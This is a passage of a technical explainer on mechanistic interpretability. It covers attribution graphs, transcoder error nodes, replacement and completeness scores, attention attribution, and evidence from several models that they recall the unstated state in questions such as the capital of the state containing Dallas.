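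An error of this size may do little harm in a single layer. The trouble starts when researchers replace every MLP at once, as they do in the full replacement model. Layer 1's error enters the residual stream, so layer 2's transcoder reads a slightly wrong vector. Its output is then off for two reasons: its own error and its response to the wrong input. If $\delta_\ell$ is how far the residual stream has drifted from the original after layer $\ell$, then with PLTs the drift is roughly

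$$\delta_\ell \approx (I + J_\ell)\,\delta_{\ell-1} + \varepsilon_\ell.$$

Here $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the error that the layer's transcoder would make on the correct input, and $J_\ell$ describes how the layer, with its transcoder in place, responds to a small change in its input. Each layer carries over the earlier drift, may amplify it, and adds new error. Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLTs only on activations from the original model, so the features were never trained on a stream that had already drifted. This is why even the largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original's top token on only about 50% of test prompts.

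In a local replacement model, an error term cancels each layer's error before the next layer reads the stream, so the drift is zero everywhere and the output exactly matches the original model's. Each layer and token position has one error node, so a 20-token prompt to a 36-layer model produces 720 of them. A reader who traces an influence back to an error node can't trace it further, because the error term corrects the output without showing what computation the replacement missed.

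In some graphs nearly every path stops this way. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had activated the refusal features. They would expect a transcoder to do badly on a prompt so unlike ordinary text, but unusual prompts are often the ones that safety researchers most want to understand.

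### Replacement and completeness scores

Anthropic measures the size of the blank with two scores. Both use the rescaled influences described earlier, where the influences entering each node are positive and add up to 1. Zhuo and colleagues write out the definitions in full. Let $w_v$ be node $v$'s total influence on the output over paths of all lengths, with the output itself counted at 1. Let $f_v$ be the share of a node's incoming influence that comes from tokens or features rather than errors. Then

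$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{v\,\in\,\text{tokens}} w_v, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v f_v}{\sum_v w_v},$$

where the sums for completeness run over the nodes that have incoming edges, namely the features and the output. Any path traced back from the output ends at either an input token or an error node, and the replacement score is the share that ends at tokens.

Suppose the output gets 0.7 of its influence from feature A, 0.1 from feature B and 0.2 from an error node. A gets 0.6 of its influence from tokens and 0.4 from an error node, while B gets all of its influence from tokens. Multiplying along the paths gives a replacement score of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.52. The remaining 0.48 comes from errors, 0.2 of it directly and 0.28 by way of A. Completeness is a weighted average over three nodes:

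| Node | Weight (influence on the output) | Share of input not from errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Feature A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Feature B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.8 | | 1.32 |

The completeness score is 1.32 / 1.8, or about 0.73. It is higher than the replacement score because it considers only each node's immediate inputs. The edge from A to the output counts as explained because A is a feature, and the error feeding into A lowers only A's term in the average. In the replacement score, an error anywhere along a path makes the whole path count as unexplained.

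Completeness can rise even when a graph explains nothing more. Suppose A reaches the output through another feature that only passes its signal on. The replacement score stays at 0.52, but none of the relay's input comes from error nodes, so including it in the average raises completeness to 2.02 / 2.5, or about 0.81. PLT graphs contain many such relays, like the seven-step Copenhagen path, which may be why PLTs look nearly as good as CLTs on completeness. On one representative prompt for the 18-layer model, "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the PLTs. The replacement scores are much further apart, at 0.61 and 0.37.

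Path length accounts for most of that difference. If about 80% of the influence at each step comes from something other than an error, the error-free share after 2.3 steps (the average path length with a CLT) is about 0.8^2.3, or 0.60. For PLTs, with 3.7 steps and 78%, the share is 0.40. These are rough calculations, but both results are close to the measured scores. The same compounding makes long chains of reasoning hard to trace even when each step looks well explained.

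Anthropic's comparisons of transcoders use unpruned graphs, while readers usually see pruned ones. When Ameisen and colleagues counted the pruned nodes as errors, a graph for an acronym prompt had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55, and 0.58 with 27. The researchers chose not to score the simplified diagrams in the case studies, which leave out still more, including dull but necessary parts such as features for "this is a math problem" in an addition prompt.

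Neither score measures whether people learn anything from a graph. By their own estimate, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Attempts to shrink the error on open models

For *The Circuits Research Landscape*, the joint survey of August 2025, researchers tested which transcoders leave the least unexplained. They trained several designs on GPT-2's activity over 100 million tokens, with roughly equal numbers of parameters, and computed replacement scores for 260 prompts. At up to a few hundred active features per token, the range most useful for graphs, CLTs generally scored higher than PLTs. The CLTs did this with a quarter as many features, because each CLT feature needs several decoders. CLTs also did better on Llama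 3.2 1B. This supports Anthropic's choice of design, though Anthropic researchers helped run the tests.

Within a single design, lower reconstruction error usually went with a higher replacement score, but this did not hold across designs. On GPT-2, skip transcoders reconstructed better than ordinary PLTs but generally had lower replacement scores. The survey attributes this to their extra linear path, which passes along everything in its input, including errors from earlier layers. All of that counts toward reconstruction, but only the part that came from features counts toward the replacement score.

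The researchers also put a full set of skip transcoders into GPT-2 at once, without error terms, and fine-tuned them to match the original model's next-token probabilities as well as each layer's output. Fine-tuning cut the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, from 0.33 to 0.20. Reconstruction was almost unchanged, with unexplained variance going from 0.226 to 0.23. The researchers had hoped that error nodes would matter less after fine-tuning, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

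The drop is small, and the researchers suggest that a different balance between the two training goals might have avoided it. Even so, the stand-in imitated GPT-2 better without becoming easier to trace. One possible reason is that transcoders trained together can learn to compensate for one another's errors. That would improve the final probabilities without removing the errors from individual layers, where the error nodes record them.

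The researchers report that error nodes blocked the important circuits "in many cases", but they don't say in what share of prompts this happened. So when someone tests a Claude finding on a small open model, a step missing from the graph is weak evidence against the finding unless the graph's scores are high near where the step should be.

The newest results come from Zhuo and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, who published in November 2026. Instead of giving every layer the same number of active features, their method ranks all features across all layers and keeps the strongest 360 for each token. The CLT can then use more features where reconstruction is hard. In practice it used about 14 in layer 16 and fewer than one, on average, in layer 36. They compared this CLT with three others, all with 32,768 features per layer:

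| How the CLT selects active features | Active features per token | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 360 across all layers (Cross-Layer TopK) | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Strongest 10 in each layer (Per-Layer TopK) | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Shared budget across a batch of tokens in training, fixed thresholds afterwards | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Learned thresholds with a sparsity penalty (JumpReLU) | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |

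*Averages over the same 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base.*

Despite its name, "Per-Layer TopK" is a cross-layer transcoder. Its features write to later layers like those of the other three, so the table does not compare cross-layer with per-layer transcoders. The prompts came from held-out text, and the researchers kept only those where the model's top prediction was correct. To exclude easy predictions, they also required that the next token be rare, that it not appear earlier in the prompt, and that the model give it a probability below about 82%.

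The gain of 0.04 in replacement score is real progress because it came without more active features, but even with the best CLT, 38% of the influence still comes from error nodes. The JumpReLU result also shows how much the scores depend on the number of active features. The JumpReLU CLT had the worst reconstruction of the four, with 32% of the variance unexplained against 27% for Cross-Layer TopK, but it still ranked second on replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid error nodes.

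Scores from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason, and because the prompts differ. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports both scores for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, using features that describe a whole turn instead of a single token. Both scores rose with the length of the conversation, but the paper doesn't establish why. So GPT-2's score of 0.723 in the fine-tuning experiment doesn't mean its graphs are better than Qwen's, which scored 0.617.

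### High scores without faithfulness

A replacement score of 1 would mean that no influence came from error nodes, but the original model might still not take the steps in the graph. Both scores use only the edges of the local replacement model, so changing the original model after the graph is built cannot affect them. Researchers have built small cases in which a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) scores well but skips a step that the model is known to take.

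Anthropic's own perturbation tests also give no reason to treat replacement or completeness scores as measures of faithfulness. Larger CLTs scored higher on both. But when the researchers perturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement model in the same way, the largest CLTs matched the direction of the original model's response slightly less well than smaller ones, and they matched its size less well too. PLTs matched the direction about as well as CLTs, despite their much lower replacement scores. The researchers suspect that freezing the normalisation factors explains much of the mismatch in size, which would be a fault of the local replacement model and not of the features.

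The scores also don't account for inactive features. A graph normally includes only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature that something else has switched off. In the work on hallucinations, features for familiar names suppressed "can't answer" features, so an ordinary graph for a familiar name would not have shown them. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This comparison requires a hypothesis in advance, which attribution graphs are supposed to make unnecessary.

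### Frozen attention

An attention head computes a vector called a query at the current token position and a vector called a key at each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query and a key is the attention score for that key's position, and the head converts these scores into weights that add up to 1. Because an attribution graph treats these weights as constants, it can't show why the head attended to one token rather than another.

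Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly shows strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier word to the output, but it explains almost nothing, because it doesn't show how the model picked out "Sally" from all the earlier words. The edges pass through no error node, so they count as fully explained in both scores.

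A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended gave an equally uninformative graph. Claude answered "B", and the graph traced this to the letter B in front of the correct option, 1945, but did not show how Claude knew that 1945 was correct. The researchers say this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases, and they chose case studies where attention was not central.

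The usual intervention tests can't reveal the problem either, because Anthropic's researchers kept attention frozen in those too. A feature that works by redirecting attention would look unimportant both in the graph and in the follow-up test. The researchers suspect this is why the word "National" has minimal influence in the graph for the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The same limitation applies to rhyming, where only attention heads can carry a planned word from the line break to the end of the line.

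### Query-key attribution

Four months later Anthropic published a method for filling this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention score, before the head converts it into a weight, is a simple product of the residual streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

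$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the query and key positions, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's query-key matrix. The features at those positions have activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $v_i$ and $v_j$. Researchers rank the terms by size to see which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention score.

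Suppose a feature for "an answer is due" has strength 2 at the end of a quiz prompt, and a "correct answer" feature has strength 3 on one of three options. If the head's matrix gives this pair a value of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to that option's score. If the other two options score zero and there are no other positions, the head puts about 91% of its attention on the correct option. If another option also scored 3, each of the two would get about 49%. The attention on an option therefore depends on the scores of the other positions too, but the method explains only the scores. Kamath and colleagues can look for the features that kept a head from attending to other positions, but only by hand.

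They also needed to know which heads carry each edge of the graph. In an ordinary attribution graph, an edge can span many layers and pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially. With ten heads per layer, a signal crossing five layers has more than 160,000 routes even if it passes through at most one head in each layer. The researchers therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. For an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, head $h$ contributes

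$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \mathrm{attention}_h(p_s, p_t),$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the matrices with which the head reads and writes information, and the last factor is its attention weight between the two positions. The price is that influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, so this part of the graph may hold only for the prompt in question. They had also tried two designs that keep transcoders for the MLPs, but errors built up across the layers and error nodes dominated the graphs.

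The method confirmed several mechanisms that Anthropic had only guessed at. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one group of heads copies information about "Aunt" onto the word "Sally". Other heads, at the second "Aunt", then attend to "Sally" because it carries a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle, and partly because it is a name. When the researchers weakened the aunt-or-uncle feature only where it affected attention, in 3% to 10% of the heads, Claude predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". When they also froze the attention of all other heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. This suggests that other heads normally compensate when some stop attending, which freezing attention would hide.

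For the French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", a few attention heads turned features for smallness into features for largeness. Suppressing the "opposite" features in those heads' queries made Claude offer synonyms such as "faible". In the quiz question, heads attended to whichever option carried a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed Claude's answer. How Claude arrived at the "correct answer" feature is only partly clear, because error nodes hid the inputs from other words.

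When Claude was asked whether a banana is yellow, Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads attended strongly from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to flip the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads responded to whether a stated sum, 18 + 5 = 23, was right. Unexpectedly, the researchers found no clear evidence that Claude first worked out a banana's colour and then compared it with the colour in the question. An analyst with only the original kind of graph could easily have imagined an intermediate step, "bananas are yellow", that the model may not take when it checks a statement.

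These are a handful of examples from a closed model, and the heads' names describe what they did on those prompts. According to a page on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a head's behaviour can look quite different on varied text than on a specific dataset. The page introduces HeadVis, a tool that examines heads across many texts and can attribute their behaviour to features. Its code is public, with a demonstration on Gemma 3, so outsiders have a starting point. In August 2025, the joint survey reported that nobody had yet reproduced the query-key method on an open model.

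Other researchers have approached attention differently. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space where queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components, including some for categories of meaning and some for binding related items. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to far fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the influence along an edge of the attribution graph then took, on average, 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. The resulting graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, whose heads may attend to a word for different reasons than the original's.

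## Two-hop recall: from Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, or hops, by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It would have to take both hops while computing a single token, without writing "Texas". Or it could have seen Dallas and Austin together so often in training that it links them directly. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model does recall the unstated fact that Dallas is in Texas on the way to its answer.

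Researchers studied this question before attribution graphs existed. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) summarises earlier work as showing that models struggle with two-hop questions unless they write out a chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues report that other studies did find genuine multi-hop reasoning, though its extent depended on the context. Answers alone can't settle the question, because a model could reach "Austin" by either route. Activation patching can show where a model holds information about the state, but only if the researcher already suspects that the state matters. An attribution graph should reveal the step without such a guess.

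### The claim about Claude

In Claude's graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features. The graph also has a direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues call this a shortcut and conclude that Claude uses both routes at once.

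The researchers tested the graph by setting one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital". Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on the Texas features. Constrained patching guarantees some of this agreement with the graph, so Claude's answers are better evidence. Claude named other state capitals when the Dallas features were suppressed, and gave completions that weren't capitals when the "say a capital" features were suppressed.

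In the most convincing test, the researchers swapped Texas for California. They built a second graph for the same question about Oakland and found the matching California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and injected the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that particular city. Some other swaps needed stronger injections, all of them with new features that did not represent a US state.

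The swap shows that Claude can go from a state to its capital when the state features are strong enough. It doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" answer depended on the Texas features, because the researchers suppressed one state and boosted another, and both changes worked against the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

### The same step in Gemma

In the joint survey of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues report a similar graph for Gemma 2 2B, which they call a relatively weak model. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Texas features became active before "say Austin" features. Gemma's graph had shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin too. Gemma comes from a different company than the first model, but this is still a single example about the same city.

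A year later, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, ran a larger test on Gemma 2 2B with 100 prompts of the same form. The unstated link was a US state in half the prompts and another country in the rest, as in "The capital of the country containing Munich is". They built the graphs with circuit-tracer and per-layer transcoders (PLTs), which don't collapse several hops into one as cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can. They pruned each graph to about 40 to 80 features and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini sort these into supernodes.

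In 97 of the 100 graphs, one of the supernodes represented the right state or country. The researchers inspected the other three by hand. Two contained suitable features that GPT-5 mini had failed to group, and one had none left after pruning. So the intermediate step also occurs outside the Dallas example, at least for Gemma and this type of question.

The figure of 97 might be slightly too high. GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and Gemma's three most likely answers while it named the groups, so it could have inferred Texas from Dallas and given that name to features that respond to Southern places in general. It was told to take names only from the feature descriptions, but a run with the prompt hidden would be a better safeguard.

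Patel and colleagues also changed the intermediate supernodes. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital and doubling them raised it, both on prompts that Gemma had originally answered correctly and on those it had got wrong. Patel and colleagues plot the result for each prompt without giving an average, so the typical size of the effect is unclear. The increase on prompts Gemma had got wrong suggests that it had sometimes identified the state, but too weakly to reach its capital. Alternatively, features for Vermont might promote any word connected with Vermont, including "Montpelier", whether or not the question is about capitals.

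Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran swaps like Anthropic's on a much larger scale and added control groups. They used Gemma 2 2B with its 2.5-million-feature CLT and one prompt for each of the 50 states, which gives 2,450 ordered pairs. For each pair, they suppressed features from the original state's graph, amplified features from the target state's, and let attention patterns change in response. They counted a swap as successful if Gemma's continuation contained the first token of the target capital.

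With the best combination of features and strengths for each pair, 72.8% of the swaps succeeded. Random features, matched in number and layer, succeeded in 0.7% of pairs, and features chosen purely for their high influence in the graph in 4.2%. But many of the successful swaps amplified features for the target capital itself, and pushing "Sacramento" features until the model says "Sacramento" is no evidence of a hop. The results for separate groups of features, all at the same default strength, are more useful:

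| Features swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| State | 24.1% |
| Capital | 19.8% |
| City and state | 15.8% |
| City and capital | 15.9% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| City, state and capital | 31.5% |

*Shares of 2,450 pairs of US states, on Gemma 2 2B.*

Swapping the state features alone changed the capital in about a quarter of pairs, which is far above chance and supports the second hop, from state to capital. Swapping the city features rarely changed the capital, although it should have done so by changing the state if Gemma works out the state from the city. Adding city features to the other swaps also made them less successful. Birardi and Paulo explain that city features encode the model's input rather than the output it should produce. The intervention may also be at fault, because it amplified features 20-fold by default, while most successful swaps in their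 later search needed a multiplier of around 2 or 7. Either way, these swaps provide much better evidence for the second hop than for the first.

The same method worked on some other two-hop questions. When the prompt asked who wrote the book in which a character appears, swapping only the book features redirected 63.3% of answers, while swapping the character features redirected 8.9%. But when the prompt asked for the first name of a painting's creator, swapping the painter features succeeded in 1.1% of pairs.

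### Tracing the hop through neurons

All of these tests on Gemma depend on transcoders, so a fault that transcoders share could affect every one of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead traced the model's own neurons, the values between an MLP's two matrices. The four researchers, from Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, had no part in the Claude papers.

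Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Most researchers had dismissed neurons as too hard to interpret and too numerous for a compact circuit. The earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. The MLP's hidden values are more natural units because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, and switching to them made circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier studies had also mostly estimated importance with integrated gradients, which averages a component's effect over a series of partial changes and can be noisy in deep models.

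Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method called RelP. They run the model as usual, then make a single backward pass in which they hold attention patterns, normalisation factors and the non-linear parts of the MLPs constant. The score of a neuron $v$ on prompt $x$ is

$$\alpha(v) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $v(x)$ is its activation and $m$ is the output they want to explain, for example the summed logits of the five likeliest tokens. One further correction is necessary because the MLPs in Llama multiply pairs of values. If a model multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6, the formula credits each input with the full 6, or 12 in total. RelP halves the gradient at every such multiplication, so each input gets 3 and the credit adds up to 6.

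These graphs use the model's own neurons, so they have no reconstruction error and need no error nodes. Like other attribution graphs, they treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain how the model computes those patterns.

To compare circuit sizes, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They kept only the highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their average values, and measured how much of the preference survived:

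$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average value. About 200 neurons were enough to bring this ratio close to 1. Sparse autoencoder circuits of the same size did no better. This removes one argument against using neurons, but the comparison didn't include transcoders, and a small circuit can still be hard to interpret.

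The researchers then gave 50 questions about state capitals to the chat version of the model. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold. They picked out 23 of these using automatic descriptions of what each neuron responds to, and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group, which contained only two neurons, made the model name the capitals of other states, as happened in Claude. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, although the researchers could choose any multiplier between −4 and 4 for each.

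Arora and colleagues varied the strength of a "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal value. On most of the 50 questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would have no obvious reason to answer "Texas" instead. The result therefore suggests that Llama first identifies the state and then uses this neuron to produce the capital.

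The six groups match Anthropic's closely, which is less surprising given that people selected 23 neurons out of 257 with the Claude result in mind. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, automates this step. Its system records which prompt tokens drive each neuron and which output tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses. It then groups neurons with similar profiles, and language models write the labels.

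On the Dallas question, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing a group for the first token of capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. The intermediate step therefore appears in a third company's model, using a method that needs neither transcoders nor a person to choose the groups.

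Graphs built from neurons may still be harder to interpret than graphs built from transcoder features. In an appendix, Patel and colleagues applied their labelling procedure to Gemma's raw neurons on the same 100 capital questions, using the ADAG code to build the graphs. GPT-5 mini assigned 60.2% of transcoder features to supernodes, but only 21.6% of neurons. For Burlington, the Vermont supernode was present in the transcoder graph and missing from the neuron graph. They don't report how often this happened, so the neuron graphs can't be compared with the 97 out of 100 result. Gemma may still have used Vermont as an intermediate step, because the concept could be spread over many neurons that individually look meaningless. Llama's larger size may also make its neurons easier to label.

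### How much goes by the shortcut

These tests make it likely that all three models can go through the state, but they provide much less evidence about how much influence takes that route and how much takes the shortcut. In principle, one could calculate this split from a graph. Suppose the rescaled edges are 0.8 from Dallas to Texas, 0.5 from Texas to "say Austin", and 0.2 directly from Dallas to "say Austin". The two-hop path has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the shortcut carries 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or a third, of the influence from Dallas. Patel and colleagues could compute this share for all 100 prompts, but they report only whether the intermediate supernode was present and what happened when they changed it.

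Such a calculation would depend heavily on the labels. In the Llama circuit, the "Dallas" group has two neurons. According to their automatic descriptions, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. An edge from these neurons to "say Austin" belongs to the two-hop route if they represent Texas, but is a shortcut if they represent Dallas.

Interventions don't give the share directly either. In the ADAG experiment, the researchers removed a group that combined Dallas and Texas neurons, so it probably contained part of both routes. Other neurons may also have carried the same information. The 52.7% that remained for "Austin" is therefore not a reliable measure of the part that travels by the shortcut. Probabilities are also a poor measure of contributions because they flatten out near 100%. The odds in favour of "Austin" fell from about 28 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1,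 a much bigger loss than the drop from 96.5% to 52.7% suggests.

A better experiment would remove only the state features and compare the effect on well-known cities and obscure towns. A model is unlikely to have memorised a direct link between an obscure town and its state capital, so the state features should matter more for those towns. If they mattered equally for both, direct links would probably play only a minor role.

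### How reliable the labels are

Every result about a "Texas" step depends on a person or program deciding which features represent Texas. Patel and colleagues say this takes one to two hours per graph by hand. In their automated procedure, GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge or drop groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

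They compared these groups with groups made by humans on 15 graphs that come with circuit-tracer, none of them about state capitals. In one test, a language model was given a group's description and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick the five of ten texts that activated features in the group.

| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Picked the right feature | Picked the right texts |
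|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 48.5 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups do clearly better on the feature test, but that test favours them because GPT-5 mini formed its groups by reading feature descriptions, and the test measures whether descriptions in the same group resemble each other. People may have grouped features for other reasons, such as their position in the graph. On the test that uses the original texts, human and automatic groups of similar size perform about equally well.

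Neither test measures whether the groups explain how the model gets its answer, so labels can be consistent without describing how it does so. Patel and colleagues showed this with about 200 addition problems. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernode names described a step in the arithmetic, and most named digits or symbols. Yet in the 20 graphs they scored, the groups got 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. The capitals task is easier in this respect because the expected step has an obvious name.

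Birardi and Paulo label features by a different method, which they call probe prompting. A language model writes four or five short prompts related to the original, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The researchers record where each feature is most active in each prompt, then use fixed rules to turn that pattern into a label. A feature that peaks on "Texas" every time gets the label "Texas". A later-layer feature that peaks on small words just before "Texas" gets the label "say Texas".

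The extra prompts can correct a misleading impression from a single prompt. In the Dallas prompt, one feature was active on the word "is" and looked like a detector for that word. Across the other prompts it also peaked on "the" and "as", and all these positions came just before "capital". The rules therefore labelled it "say capital".

For the Dallas graph, probe prompting sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. When Birardi and Paulo counted everything outside these groups as unexplained, the replacement score was 0.53. A human annotation of the same graph, with 21 features in five supernodes, scored 0.30. So the automatic grouping accounts for more of the influence, but nearly half still runs through errors or unlabeled features.

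Patel and colleagues had intervened only on their own automatic groups. Birardi and Paulo also intervened on human groups, to compare how well the two sets of labels predict what the features do. They tried to change the answer to each of the other 49 states' prompts to "Austin". They succeeded for 40 states using the automatic groups for Texas, 38 using the human groups, and none when they shuffled the human labels among the same features. Using the 100 most influential features, without labels, worked for 6. The comparison with the unlabelled features is uneven, because the labelled groups allowed seven combinations of city, state and capital features per state and the unlabelled set allowed only one. Counted by individual combination, the success rates were 30.1% for the automatic groups, 26.2% for the human groups and 12.2% for the unlabelled features.

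Amplifying an average of 4 human-labeled features at a time gave nearly the same result as amplifying an average of 96.5 automatically labeled ones. This suggests that the annotator had found the features that matter most, and that many features in the automatic groups added little. However, both cases used automatic groups for the 49 original states, so the comparison isn't purely between human and automatic labeling.

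Some failures came from wrong labels. In one swap from Vermont to Kansas, Gemma named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. Birardi and Paulo conclude that the features they had labelled "Kansas" seem to represent cities in Kansas. An attribution graph with that label would show a hop through the state, although the features in the middle represented something else.

Labels can also be wrong because annotators typically look only at the words on which a feature or neuron is active, while the cause may lie much earlier in the text. For ADAG, Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced what had activated them. The eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. They also scored descriptions by how well a language model could use them to predict the behaviour of a group of neurons.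 On the Dallas circuit, human and automatic descriptions were about equally good for predicting which input tokens mattered, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. For predicting effects on the output, human descriptions scored 0.65 and automatic ones 0.81. The automatic method had an advantage because it could submit the best of 20 attempts, but the human score is low enough to matter for labels like "say Austin", which are claims about what a group of neurons does to the output.

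## When a cross-layer transcoder skips a step the model takes

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can leave out an intermediate step that the model takes. Because its features write to several layers, an early one may directly supply a result that the original model works out in two stages. The missing step then has no node in the graph for someone to check, unlike a wrong label such as "Kansas" on features for cities in Kansas. Ameisen and colleagues raised the possibility of skipped steps when they introduced their method, but it is hard to prove that one has occurred in a real language model because nobody has an independent list of the steps the model takes.

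In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) started with a tiny network whose weights they set by hand. The work began as a one-week project. None of the four researchers worked on the Claude papers, though they thank Michael Hanna and Anthropic's Joshua Batson for comments.

### A network with a known second step

The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The network has two MLP layers, a residual stream and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

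$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Neuron $e$ is 1 when $a$ is +1 and $b$ is −1, and 0 otherwise. Neuron $f$ covers the opposite case, and $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If both pairs differ, the sum of the first four neurons is 2 and $i$ is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and $i$ is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

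For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the first layer gives $e = 1$ and $g = 1$, and the second gives $i = 1$. Setting $e$ to 0 before the second layer uses it lowers the sum to 1 and $i$ to 0, so the answer depends on the first layer's results.

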